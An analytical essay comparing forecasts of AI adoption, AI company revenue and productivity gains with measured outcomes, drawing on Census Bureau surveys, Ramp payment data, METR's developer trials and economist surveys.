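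The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* finds that firms' predictions of AI use were off by an average of 2 percentage points or less. A 2-point miss is large for the early years, since it is an error of 40% when 5% of firms use AI but only 8% when 25% do. The share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, or about 1.6 points every six months, so someone who assumed no growth over each six months would also have been within 2 points on average.

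Firms' forecasts have been more accurate since November 2025. The share using AI has risen by about 4 percentage points every six months, and firms' expectations have come within one or two points of the result. Highfill and Samuels suggest that firms are learning to judge where they can use AI, but the researchers want a longer data series before calling the improvement a trend. The steady rise in adoption may also have made it easier to forecast.

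The accuracy of firms' forecasts varied widely between industries, but part of the variation is noise. Goldschlag puts the standard error of an industry's figure at 1 to 3 points, as large as many of the changes firms were trying to predict. In November 2025, finance and insurance firms and professional, scientific and technical firms each expected AI use to rise by about 3 points in six months, and both groups underestimated their growth, according to TechInformed. Firms in education, wholesale trade and manufacturing had expected to add 5 to 6 points.

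### The Census Bureau's two changes of wording

In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking firms only about AI used in producing goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from about 10% to 17.3%. Interviews had shown that the old question was misleading. Some respondents thought it did not apply to them because they did not see their business as a producer of goods or services. Others first answered no, then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* gives these reasons, quoting a Bureau document. Ramp processes business spending and publishes a rival measure of AI adoption.

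The change weakens the test of firms' forecasts, because a firm that rightly expected not to use AI in production could count as a user six months later for drafting job advertisements with it. Expectations gathered between about mid-May and November 2025 therefore have no comparable outcome. When Highfill and Samuels published their paper in July 2026, few of the expectations gathered under the new wording could yet be checked. Their finding that firms have lately forecast well depends heavily on those few. The figures since July support it, with firms now slightly underestimating their use of AI.

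The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The survey now uses the term "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The national figure hardly moved, from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25%. Among health care and social assistance businesses it fell from 27.6% to 24.6%, which may be noise or may mean the new name confused some respondents.

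### Why other measures of adoption are higher

The Census Bureau's figure is the lowest of the widely quoted ones. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares it with Ramp's payment data and a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. The table adds a survey of executives from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) and the worker survey behind Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

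| Measure | Population | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | US businesses with employees | Early November 2026 | 25% |
| Census Bureau survey, large firms | US businesses with 250 or more employees | Average of six rounds to early October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Worker survey | Employed US adults aged 18 to 64, generative AI only | August 2026 | 40.5% |
| Ramp's payment data | Ramp's US business customers that paid for AI in the month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
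| Executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| McKinsey survey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | May to June 2026 | Nearly nine in ten |

Much of the spread in adoption estimates comes from how heavily each measure weights large firms. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% if each firm counted equally and 56% if firms were weighted by employment. Surveys of workers also tend to give higher rates than counts of firms because they mostly reach people at larger firms.

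Managers and workers may also give different answers about the same firm. Using Census Bureau data, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function around the end of 2025, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. Some workers use AI without their firm formally adopting it. About one in ten respondents told the Bureau they did not know whether their business used AI.

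Payment data avoid faulty survey answers, but they leave out free tools and AI features inside other software, and they do not show how much firms use what they buy, as FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out. Ramp's customers have chosen to run their spending through a software company, so they may be keener on new software than most firms. Ramp also uses its index to promote its spending reports.

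Ramp's estimate of the share of firms using AI rose from 46.6% in December 2025 to 55.9% in September 2026, while the Census Bureau's rose from about 18% to 24%. How accurate a forecast of the adoption level looks depends most on which measure is used. The two measures are closer on growth, so growth forecasts can be scored more fairly. Customers' spending on AI rose far faster than the share of firms using it.

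### How much work AI touches

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast depth of use, measured as the percentage of US work hours assisted by generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). The median expert forecast was 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. The median forecast from members of the public was 10% for 2030. The expert figures also appear on Manifold's prediction market on the same question, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*

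The panel will settle the question with the worker survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, or a similar one. They ask a national online sample of adults aged 18 to 64 about their use of generative AI at work and how much time it saves them. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), they estimated that AI assisted between 1% and 7% of all work hours. The range is wide, and the estimate relies on respondents' recollections.

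The organizers showed the panelists a starting value of 2%, from an early version of that study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, take the midpoint, 4.1%, as the corrected baseline. By that measure, AI use had already reached the panel's 2025 forecast in 2024, although the panelists thought they were predicting a doubling.

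The survey put the share at 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, and at 5.3% in August. If the panel's forecasts refer to the end of each year and growth between them is steady, they imply a share of about 5% in August 2026. The panel was therefore almost exactly right about the level but greatly overestimated growth. It expected the share to reach two and a half times the starting value by August, while the measured share reached only 1.3 times its corrected starting value.

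The growth comparison is probably the better test of what the panelists believed, since they had to build their forecasts on the 2% figure they were given. But some may have distrusted that figure or thought mainly about where AI use would end up, in which case comparing levels would be fairer. The median answer doesn't show which approach the panelists took, so the panel's 2025 figure is weak evidence either way about whether experts overestimate adoption.

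Projections for 2030 depend heavily on whether the August 2026 figures are included. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of workers used generative AI for work in May, but the share fell to 40.5% in August. Survey rounds average about 4,500 people, so chance alone would not usually produce a drop that large. The drop may reflect August holidays, a different mix of respondents, or a real fall in use. If the share of work hours assisted by AI keeps growing at its average rate from November 2024 to May 2026, it will reach about 23% by the end of 2030, but only about 10% if the average is taken through August 2026. The experts' forecast of 18% falls between these figures, and the public's forecast matches the lower one.

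### Comparison with the personal computer

The personal computer (PC) is the usual standard for judging whether workers are taking up AI slowly. Bick and colleagues measured each technology from its first mass-market product and found that, by late 2024, generative AI had spread at work as fast as the PC. According to the tracker, AI is now well ahead, having reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time the PC took.

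The early and later comparisons are consistent because the PC's spread slowed. IBM launched its PC in 1981, and by 1984, 24.6% of employed adults used a computer at work. The share reached 49.8% in 1997, according to figures Goldschlag cites, so it grew by about 2 percentage points a year and passed 44% around 1994. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and two years later 27% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week. By the second quarter of 2026, that share was 39.2%. A forecaster who expected AI to follow the PC's path after late 2024 would have predicted about 30%.

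The comparison with PCs is somewhat biased in AI's favor, because a firm had to buy a PC for each worker and find a place to put it, while most people can open a chatbot in the browser of a computer they already have. Early adoption has been quick, but workers use generative AI in only 5.3% of their work hours.

### Predictions about agents

Public predictions by company leaders are harder to score than survey answers because the leaders rarely say how to measure the outcome. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) might "join the workforce" that year and materially change the output of companies.

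The part about joining the workforce is almost impossible to get wrong, since one firm with one agent would satisfy it, and Altman only said it might happen. The part about output can be roughly checked, and for the typical firm, Altman's date was too early. In the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. More than two thirds of the executives regularly used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

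There is less evidence for 2026. BCG (2026), a consultancy that advises companies on AI, reports that nearly half of the people it surveyed said their role had shifted toward managing and directing AI instead of doing the work themselves. That is consistent with agents arriving about a year late, but for some respondents the change in role may only have meant writing prompts for a chatbot. The Census Bureau lists virtual agents among its examples of AI, but it records a single yes or no for all the examples, so its data don't show the use of agents separately.

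The worker survey may miss work done by agents because it counts the hours in which people use AI. An agent that works alone for three hours might take ten minutes of somebody's time. If people handed more of their work to agents, the share of human work hours assisted by AI could fall while AI did more of the work. The August dip is too small and too recent to show that this is happening. But the panel's question about 2030 depends on the same measure, so it could understate adoption in the firms where it is most advanced.

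Some observers erred in the opposite direction and saw a slowdown that did not last. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of Census Bureau data titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI had slipped from around 14% in July to 12%. A forecast of further decline would have been badly wrong. Under the broader wording, about 30% of these firms used AI in February 2026 and about 41% in October. The change of wording explains the jump between the two series, but not the rise of more than 10 points over the following eight months.

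## Why did AI revenue exceed the forecasts?

AI companies' revenue grew much faster than the share of firms using AI, and it exceeded nearly every forecast whose target date has passed. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that forecasters overestimate adoption. In the best-documented underestimate, about half of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The rest came from growth that forecasters didn't expect, mostly at Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses and above all to programmers.

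Forecasts of AI revenue usually refer to run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, typically one month's, scaled up to a year. A fast-growing company's run rate is much higher than its revenue over the past year. Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion during 2025, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), but ended the year with a run rate of about $9 billion.

AI Digest's respondents and Ajeya Cotra forecast the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for the end of 2025. The *AI 2027* scenario included a run rate for the leading company, which its writers compare with OpenAI's. Early in 2026 Anthropic projected its revenue for the year, The Information reported. The table's last column converts each miss into time, assuming for 2025 that revenue grew at a steady percentage rate.

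| Forecast | Predicted | Result | How early revenue reached the predicted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents: three companies' run rate, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | About five months |
| Cotra: the same quantity | About $17 billion | About $30.5 billion | Between four and five months |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's run rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About one month |
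| Anthropic: its revenue for all of 2026 | At most $18 billion | $33.2 billion in nine months | Almost six months |

Revenue was growing almost fivefold a year, so the respondents' twofold error amounted to less than half a year of growth. Measured in time, their forecast for the hacking benchmark Cybench was off by about the same amount.

### Where the 2025 forecasts went wrong

The AI Digest survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true run rate at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, with $5.5 billion at OpenAI and $0.9 billion at Anthropic. The starting figure was too low by a factor of

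6.4 ÷ 4.7 = 1.36.

The median forecast implied growth of 16 ÷ 4.7, or 3.4-fold. Revenue actually grew 30.4 ÷ 6.4, or 4.75-fold, so respondents underestimated growth by a factor of

4.75 ÷ 3.4 = 1.40.

Multiplying 1.36 by 1.40 gives 1.9, which is the whole miss.

This split assumes that respondents would have applied the same growth rate to a correct starting figure, and some might not have. Many of those who explained their answers extrapolated from revenue doubling or tripling each year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Others may have thought the question was about revenue for the whole year. Epoch AI found that nine of the 33 written explanations clearly referred to annualized revenue, two clearly referred to full-year revenue and 22 were too vague to tell.

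Cotra placed third in the survey but still missed by almost as much as the median. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had misread the question as being about the full year, for which her answer of $17 billion would have been about right. She thought the misreading made little difference, though, because she had reached her answer by multiplying the survey's starting figure. Her multiplier of about 3.8, applied to $6.4 billion, gives $24 billion, about a fifth below the result.

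Most of the unexpected growth happened at Anthropic. If both companies had grown 3.4-fold in 2025, OpenAI would have ended the year at about $19 billion and Anthropic at about $3 billion. They actually reached about $20 billion and $9 billion. Anthropic's extra $6 billion is about two thirds of the total shortfall that remains after correcting the starting figure. *AI 2027* came so close partly because AI Futures Project scored it against OpenAI alone, and partly because it was written with a few months' more data than most of AI Digest's respondents had.

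### Forecasts for 2026

Anthropic also underestimated its own revenue. It had just raised its projection for 2026 by 20%, to as much as $18 billion, which would have quadrupled its sales. It closed a $30 billion funding round that February, so it had a reason to show investors high numbers. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, its revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. If revenue grows by 28% in the fourth quarter, the total for 2026 will be $55 billion, the amount Anthropic had projected for 2027.

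Anthropic's forecasts were low even for the next few weeks. Around the start of June, it expected $10.9 billion in revenue for the quarter ending that month and told investors that its run rate would pass $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The run rate reached $65 billion.

Extrapolating from past revenue predicted Anthropic's growth better than the company's own plan did. Epoch AI fitted exponential curves to past revenue and found growth of about 10 times a year at Anthropic and 3.4 times at OpenAI. The companies were reportedly planning for 2026 growth of at most 4 times and about 2.2 times. Epoch AI warned that such growth often slows as companies get bigger. It projected that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion, but Anthropic had already passed $47 billion in May, according to *Anthropic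 revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026).

Cotra's median forecast for the three companies' combined run rate in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of $60 billion to $300 billion. She described the median as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times her figure for 2025, and a fivefold increase would be about $150 billion. By the end of October, Anthropic alone was at about $80 billion by Sacra's estimate, and OpenAI had passed $40 billion in the summer. The combined run rate has therefore probably passed her median, though it is well within her range.

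### How much the accounting matters

OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud platforms differently. If a customer pays $100 to use a model through Amazon's cloud service and Amazon keeps $30, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $30 expense, while OpenAI would record $70 of revenue. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through such platforms, and using OpenAI's method would cut Anthropic's run rate by 20% to 40%, according to FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026).

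The difference is too small to explain the forecasting errors. Taking 40% off Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 would lower the three companies' total to about $27 billion, still 1.7 times what AI Digest's respondents expected. Taking 40% off Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 leaves about $20 billion, more than the company had projected for the whole year. Anthropic has also used the same method since 2023, so its growth rates are comparable over time.

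Comparisons between the two companies are less reliable, because the full 40% cut would have put Anthropic's July run rate at $39 billion, about the same as OpenAI's.

### A few customers, and mostly code

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It grew 3.5-fold while the share of US firms using AI rose only from about 18% to about 24%. The two figures cover different populations, since the companies also sell to households and customers abroad. But most of the difference must come from customers spending more, because the number of firms using AI grew by only about a third.

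A small number of customers bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each and together provided 74% of revenue, according to Sacra. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. Anthropic has become less dependent on its very largest buyers. Just two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025, while the five largest accounted for about a quarter in the first nine months of 2026.

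Anthropic has not named the two customers. According to 程 (2026), in the Chinese-language article *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools. If the investors guessed right, counting these as two customers makes demand look more concentrated than it is, because programmers at many firms pay for Cursor, which pays Anthropic.

Existing customers have also increased their spending. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total, even after accounting for those who had left. Total revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier, so those customers probably account for most of the growth.

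Programming is the main reason one customer can spend so much. A coding agent calls the model repeatedly as it reads files, makes changes and runs tests, so it uses the model far more than a person asking questions in a chat, and customers pay for most of that use by volume. FutureSearch, which makes AI-assisted forecasts, reports that employers on Anthropic's enterprise plan pay less than $75 a month for the average user who doesn't use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and about 20 times as much for each of the top 5% of those who do.

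Claude Code's revenue run rate rose from $0.5 billion in September 2025 to $8 billion in May 2026, and outside trackers put it near $15 billion by August. The August estimate would be a little under a quarter of Anthropic's total, and it excludes tools that other companies build on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's prospectus gives no figure for Claude Code.

Revenue also depends little on how many people use a product. Emarketer expects 5.4% of US internet users to use Claude in 2026 and 36.6% to use ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, yet Anthropic's reported revenue run rate is higher than OpenAI's. Someone who forecast revenue from user numbers would have ranked the two companies in the wrong order.

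### Better models or wider use?

You and Bye ask whether revenue is growing because models are getting better (progress) or because more people are taking up what models can already do (diffusion). If diffusion is the main cause, growth should slow within a few years, from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50% a year, and eventually to the 20% to 30% of a mature technology company. If each improvement in the models opens up new uses, revenue could keep growing quickly for as long as the models improve.

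They point out that something similar happened with ChatGPT. OpenAI made about $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then took its run rate to $1 billion in 2023, a more than tenfold rise, and growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents may have crossed a similar threshold when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If so, growth should slow until models cross another, perhaps by handling large projects or office work outside programming.

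Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year, about as fast as the leading companies' combined revenue grew in 2025. Sacra's estimate for October implies slower growth, about 2.3-fold a year.

The slowdown could mean that coding agents have already reached their keenest customers. Limited supply and lower prices may also explain it. Anthropic says it has been short of computing capacity, which limits how much it can sell. Nolan reports that price cuts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so use grew faster than revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. FutureSearch has repeatedly revised its median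 forecast for Anthropic's run rate in May 2027, from $93 billion in June to $140 billion in August, $112 billion in October and $128 billion in November.

The ninefold rise in spending by existing customers fits both explanations. A programmer might give the new models longer tasks because they can finish them, which would be progress. A firm might also extend Claude Code from a trial team to all its engineers, which would be diffusion inside the firm. Separating the two would require data on spending per user at firms where the number of users stayed the same, and Anthropic has not published any.

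Revenue depends on both capability and adoption, but forecasters seem to have misjudged adoption for 2025. AI Digest's respondents and Cotra predicted models' test scores well but badly underestimated how much customers would pay to use the models.

Customers may have been paying for an ability that the benchmarks didn't measure, such as working reliably through a long task. If so, the forecasters did underestimate capability. But their forecast for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark closest to what programmers were buying, was too high, so underestimating capability is unlikely to explain the whole revenue error.

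Revenue is a much weaker sign of absorption. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500 each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. In the third quarter, their payments came to less than 0.1% of their total expenses. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules. Some outside experts suspect that many of these customers were querying Anthropic's models in bulk to train their own.

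Customers can also quickly stop paying. At the end of September, they had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases from Anthropic, less than it had sold in the previous three months. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies as in a phase of "sticker shock" over the cost of AI. Anthropic's sales still rose by $5.4 billion in the following quarter.

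## Have the gains from using AI matched the forecasts?

In the clearest test so far, from early 2025, programmers and outside experts greatly overestimated how much time AI would save. Newer tools probably do save programmers time, though researchers have struggled to measure how much. Most forecasts for whole firms and the economy run to 2028 or later, and US productivity growth so far is consistent with several of them.

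### METR's trials with programmers

In the first half of 2025, METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to do their ordinary work, with AI for some tasks and without it for others. They were regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the projects had over a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

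Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether to allow AI on each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they had to work without generative AI. Because the assignment was random, the two sets of tasks should have been about equally hard.

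Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or finished changes. AI can raise both without getting more done, by writing wordier code or splitting a job into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this by fixing the tasks in advance and measuring how long each took, including corrections after another developer's review:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1.

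A negative S means that AI saved time. The table compares the forecasts with the result.

| Who estimated | When | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | Forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts | Forecast | −38% |
| The developers | Before starting the tasks | −24% |
| The developers | After the study | −20% |
| Measured result | | +19% |

The economists expected a task that took 100 minutes without AI to take 61 minutes with it, but it took the developers 119. The confidence interval, the range of effects consistent with the data, ran from 2% to 39% slower. The experts had read a detailed description of the study and could earn up to $50 each for an accurate forecast. They had some reason for optimism, since earlier studies had found that AI cut the time for coding tasks by 21% and 56%. But those studies used artificial tasks such as writing a very basic web server,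 which AI models have seen many examples of in training.

The developers' estimate after the study is harder to explain, because they had just done the work and were wrong by 39 percentage points. The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and nothing clear on the rest. Many of the reasons with evidence behind them were specific to this kind of work, so the researchers warned against applying the result to other settings or later models.

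The developers also chose which tasks to submit. One of them wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, so the trial may have missed work on which AI helped more. That doesn't explain the error in the developers' forecasts, because they forecast the time for the same tasks that the researchers measured.

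In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February. For the 10 developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% decrease to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% decrease to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect.

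METR called this an unreliable signal and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason, which lowers the estimate. For example, if a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time on three of them and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 15% overall. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving.

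METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more developers from taking part. Some participants left tasks unfinished when a coin flip assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, gives some idea of how much the selection might matter. It estimates an overall speedup of 6% in METR's data, with estimates from 5% to 25% for particular tasks and developers. Under assumptions chosen to favor a large effect, it estimates 20%, which is still about half of what the experts had forecast for the weaker tools of early 2025.

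Programmers' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The gain in speed is larger than the gain in value because people also use AI for less important work that they would otherwise have skipped, such as making a polished display of their data.

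Respondents also estimated that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and keen users of AI may have been more likely to reply. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more. It could check the published work of two, and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

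### What executives report

About nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

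Executives reported almost no effect from AI over the three years before the survey, but forecast gains of less than 0.5% a year over the next three. This is a sharp change, though the forecast gains are small. It is plausible because coding agents improved a great deal late in the earlier period. The survey doesn't show what executives had expected for that period, so it is no evidence that they had been too optimistic.

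Finance chiefs in the US reported larger gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 finance executives between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, they said that AI had raised labor productivity (output per worker or per hour) by 1.8% in 2025, and they expected 3.0% in 2026. The researchers also asked how much AI had changed each firm's revenue and number of employees, and used the answers to calculate a second figure:

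growth in revenue per worker ≈ growth in revenue − growth in employment.

By this measure, AI raised productivity in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services, and by about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives' direct estimate was more than twice the higher figure.

Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably comes from delay, since a firm may improve its product this year but not sell more of it until next year. Economists know this pattern from the 1980s, when computers spread through offices without any visible rise in productivity. Some call it a J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. METR's first trial suggests another explanation, that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Revenue at the same firms should catch up with the executives' estimates if delay is the cause, but not if the executives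 are overestimating.

Finance chiefs' forecasts of their own firms' sales, prices and wages a year ahead have closely matched the results. That record is weaker support for their estimates of AI's effect, because a firm can look up its sales but never directly sees how much of them it owes to AI.

The two surveys seem to conflict, but an average gain of 1.8% could come mostly from a minority of firms. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told 冯 (2026), in the Chinese-language article *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, that he thinks perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to use AI and gain a lot from it. Most have not yet used it on a large scale, and some are less productive for now because they hired people to explore AI and have no results yet. These are his impressions, not a count, but they are consistent with the nine in ten executives who saw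 no effect.

### What economists expect if AI improves quickly

Economists who forecast growth have to predict both how good AI will get and what the economy will do with it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated these predictions in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, in a survey that took eight hours on average.

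Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work.

In every scenario, AI had to do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do. The scenarios described only capability, so participants had to judge how quickly firms would adopt the systems.

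Participants first gave the probability of each scenario. They then forecast yearly growth in US gross domestic product (GDP), first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The table shows the median growth forecasts.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid scenario | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid scenario |
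|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists thought large gains in capability were more likely than not, but still expected US growth to stay close to its 2021 to 2025 average of 2.4% a year. Even if AI surpassed people at most work by 2030, they expected slower growth than the 4.06% a year that the US averaged from 1951 to 1973. In that scenario, they also expected AI to assist with only 24% of work hours in 2030. To explain their forecasts, they most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, comparing AI to electricity, cars and personal computers.

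These economists therefore did not make the mistake of underestimating capability gains while overestimating adoption. They expected capability to run ahead of its use and built the delay into their forecasts. If they are wrong, it will probably be because they expected too little.

The researchers also worked out where the economists disagreed. They combined all the economists' probability distributions for growth in 2025–29 and divided the total variance, a measure of spread, into parts. The first step uses a standard formula:

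Var(growth) = average of Var(growth within a scenario) + Var(average growth in each scenario).

The first term is large if growth is uncertain even when we know how good AI has become, and the second is large if growth depends heavily on which scenario comes true. The researchers then split each term into each economist's own uncertainty and the disagreement among economists.

| Source of the spread in growth forecasts | Share of variance |
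|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's economic effects was thus about 50 times as large as disagreement about its future capabilities. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that experts disagree mainly about the pace of AI progress. Most of the spread arises because individual economists were very unsure of their own forecasts, rather than because they disagreed with each other.

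The 0.3% is partly due to the method. The researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so disagreement about which of the two was likelier counts as disagreement about growth. Economists did disagree about that, with the middle half giving the slow scenario a probability from 17% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios, 2.0% and 2.6%, are so close that separating the scenarios would probably shift only one or two percentage points of the variance.

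A bigger worry is that two economists could both have accepted the rapid scenario but imagined different capabilities, one with excellent robots and one without. Karger and colleagues read the economists' written explanations and think this had little effect. They also concede that the survey prominently displayed past growth rates, which may have pulled the forecasts toward those rates. Few of the economists held the most extreme views about AI, so the result may not apply to the disagreement between economists and people at AI companies.

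A separate panel answered the same scenario question in February 2026 and gave rapid progress a higher probability than this group did, but its economic forecasts were similar.

### Forecasts of growth and the productivity data

In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for ten years after firms had widely adopted it. The economist Daron Acemoglu later estimated a total gain of no more than 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. His figure is for total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and equipment. Labor productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, so it usually grows faster.

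The two estimates differ about twentyfold, mostly because of their assumptions. According to Baslandze and colleagues, Aghion and Bunel used a framework similar to Acemoglu's and got estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. The estimate depends on how many tasks AI can do profitably and how many firms use it for them.

US productivity has grown faster since generative AI arrived. Output per hour in the business sector rose 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% a year from 2005 to 2022, according to Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco figures reported in International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026). If AI had caused the entire one-percentage-point increase, Goldman Sachs's forecast would look only somewhat too high.

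But AI probably did not cause most of it. The San Francisco Fed found that capital investment and more intensive use of workers and equipment contributed 1.3 points a year to recent growth, nearly double their earlier contribution. That rise explains about 0.6 points of the increase, leaving about 0.4 points for everything else, including any gains from using AI at work. Some of the investment went into data centers and chips for AI. That part of the growth is also an effect of AI, but it comes from building the technology, and firms can build data centers long before anyone benefits much from using them.

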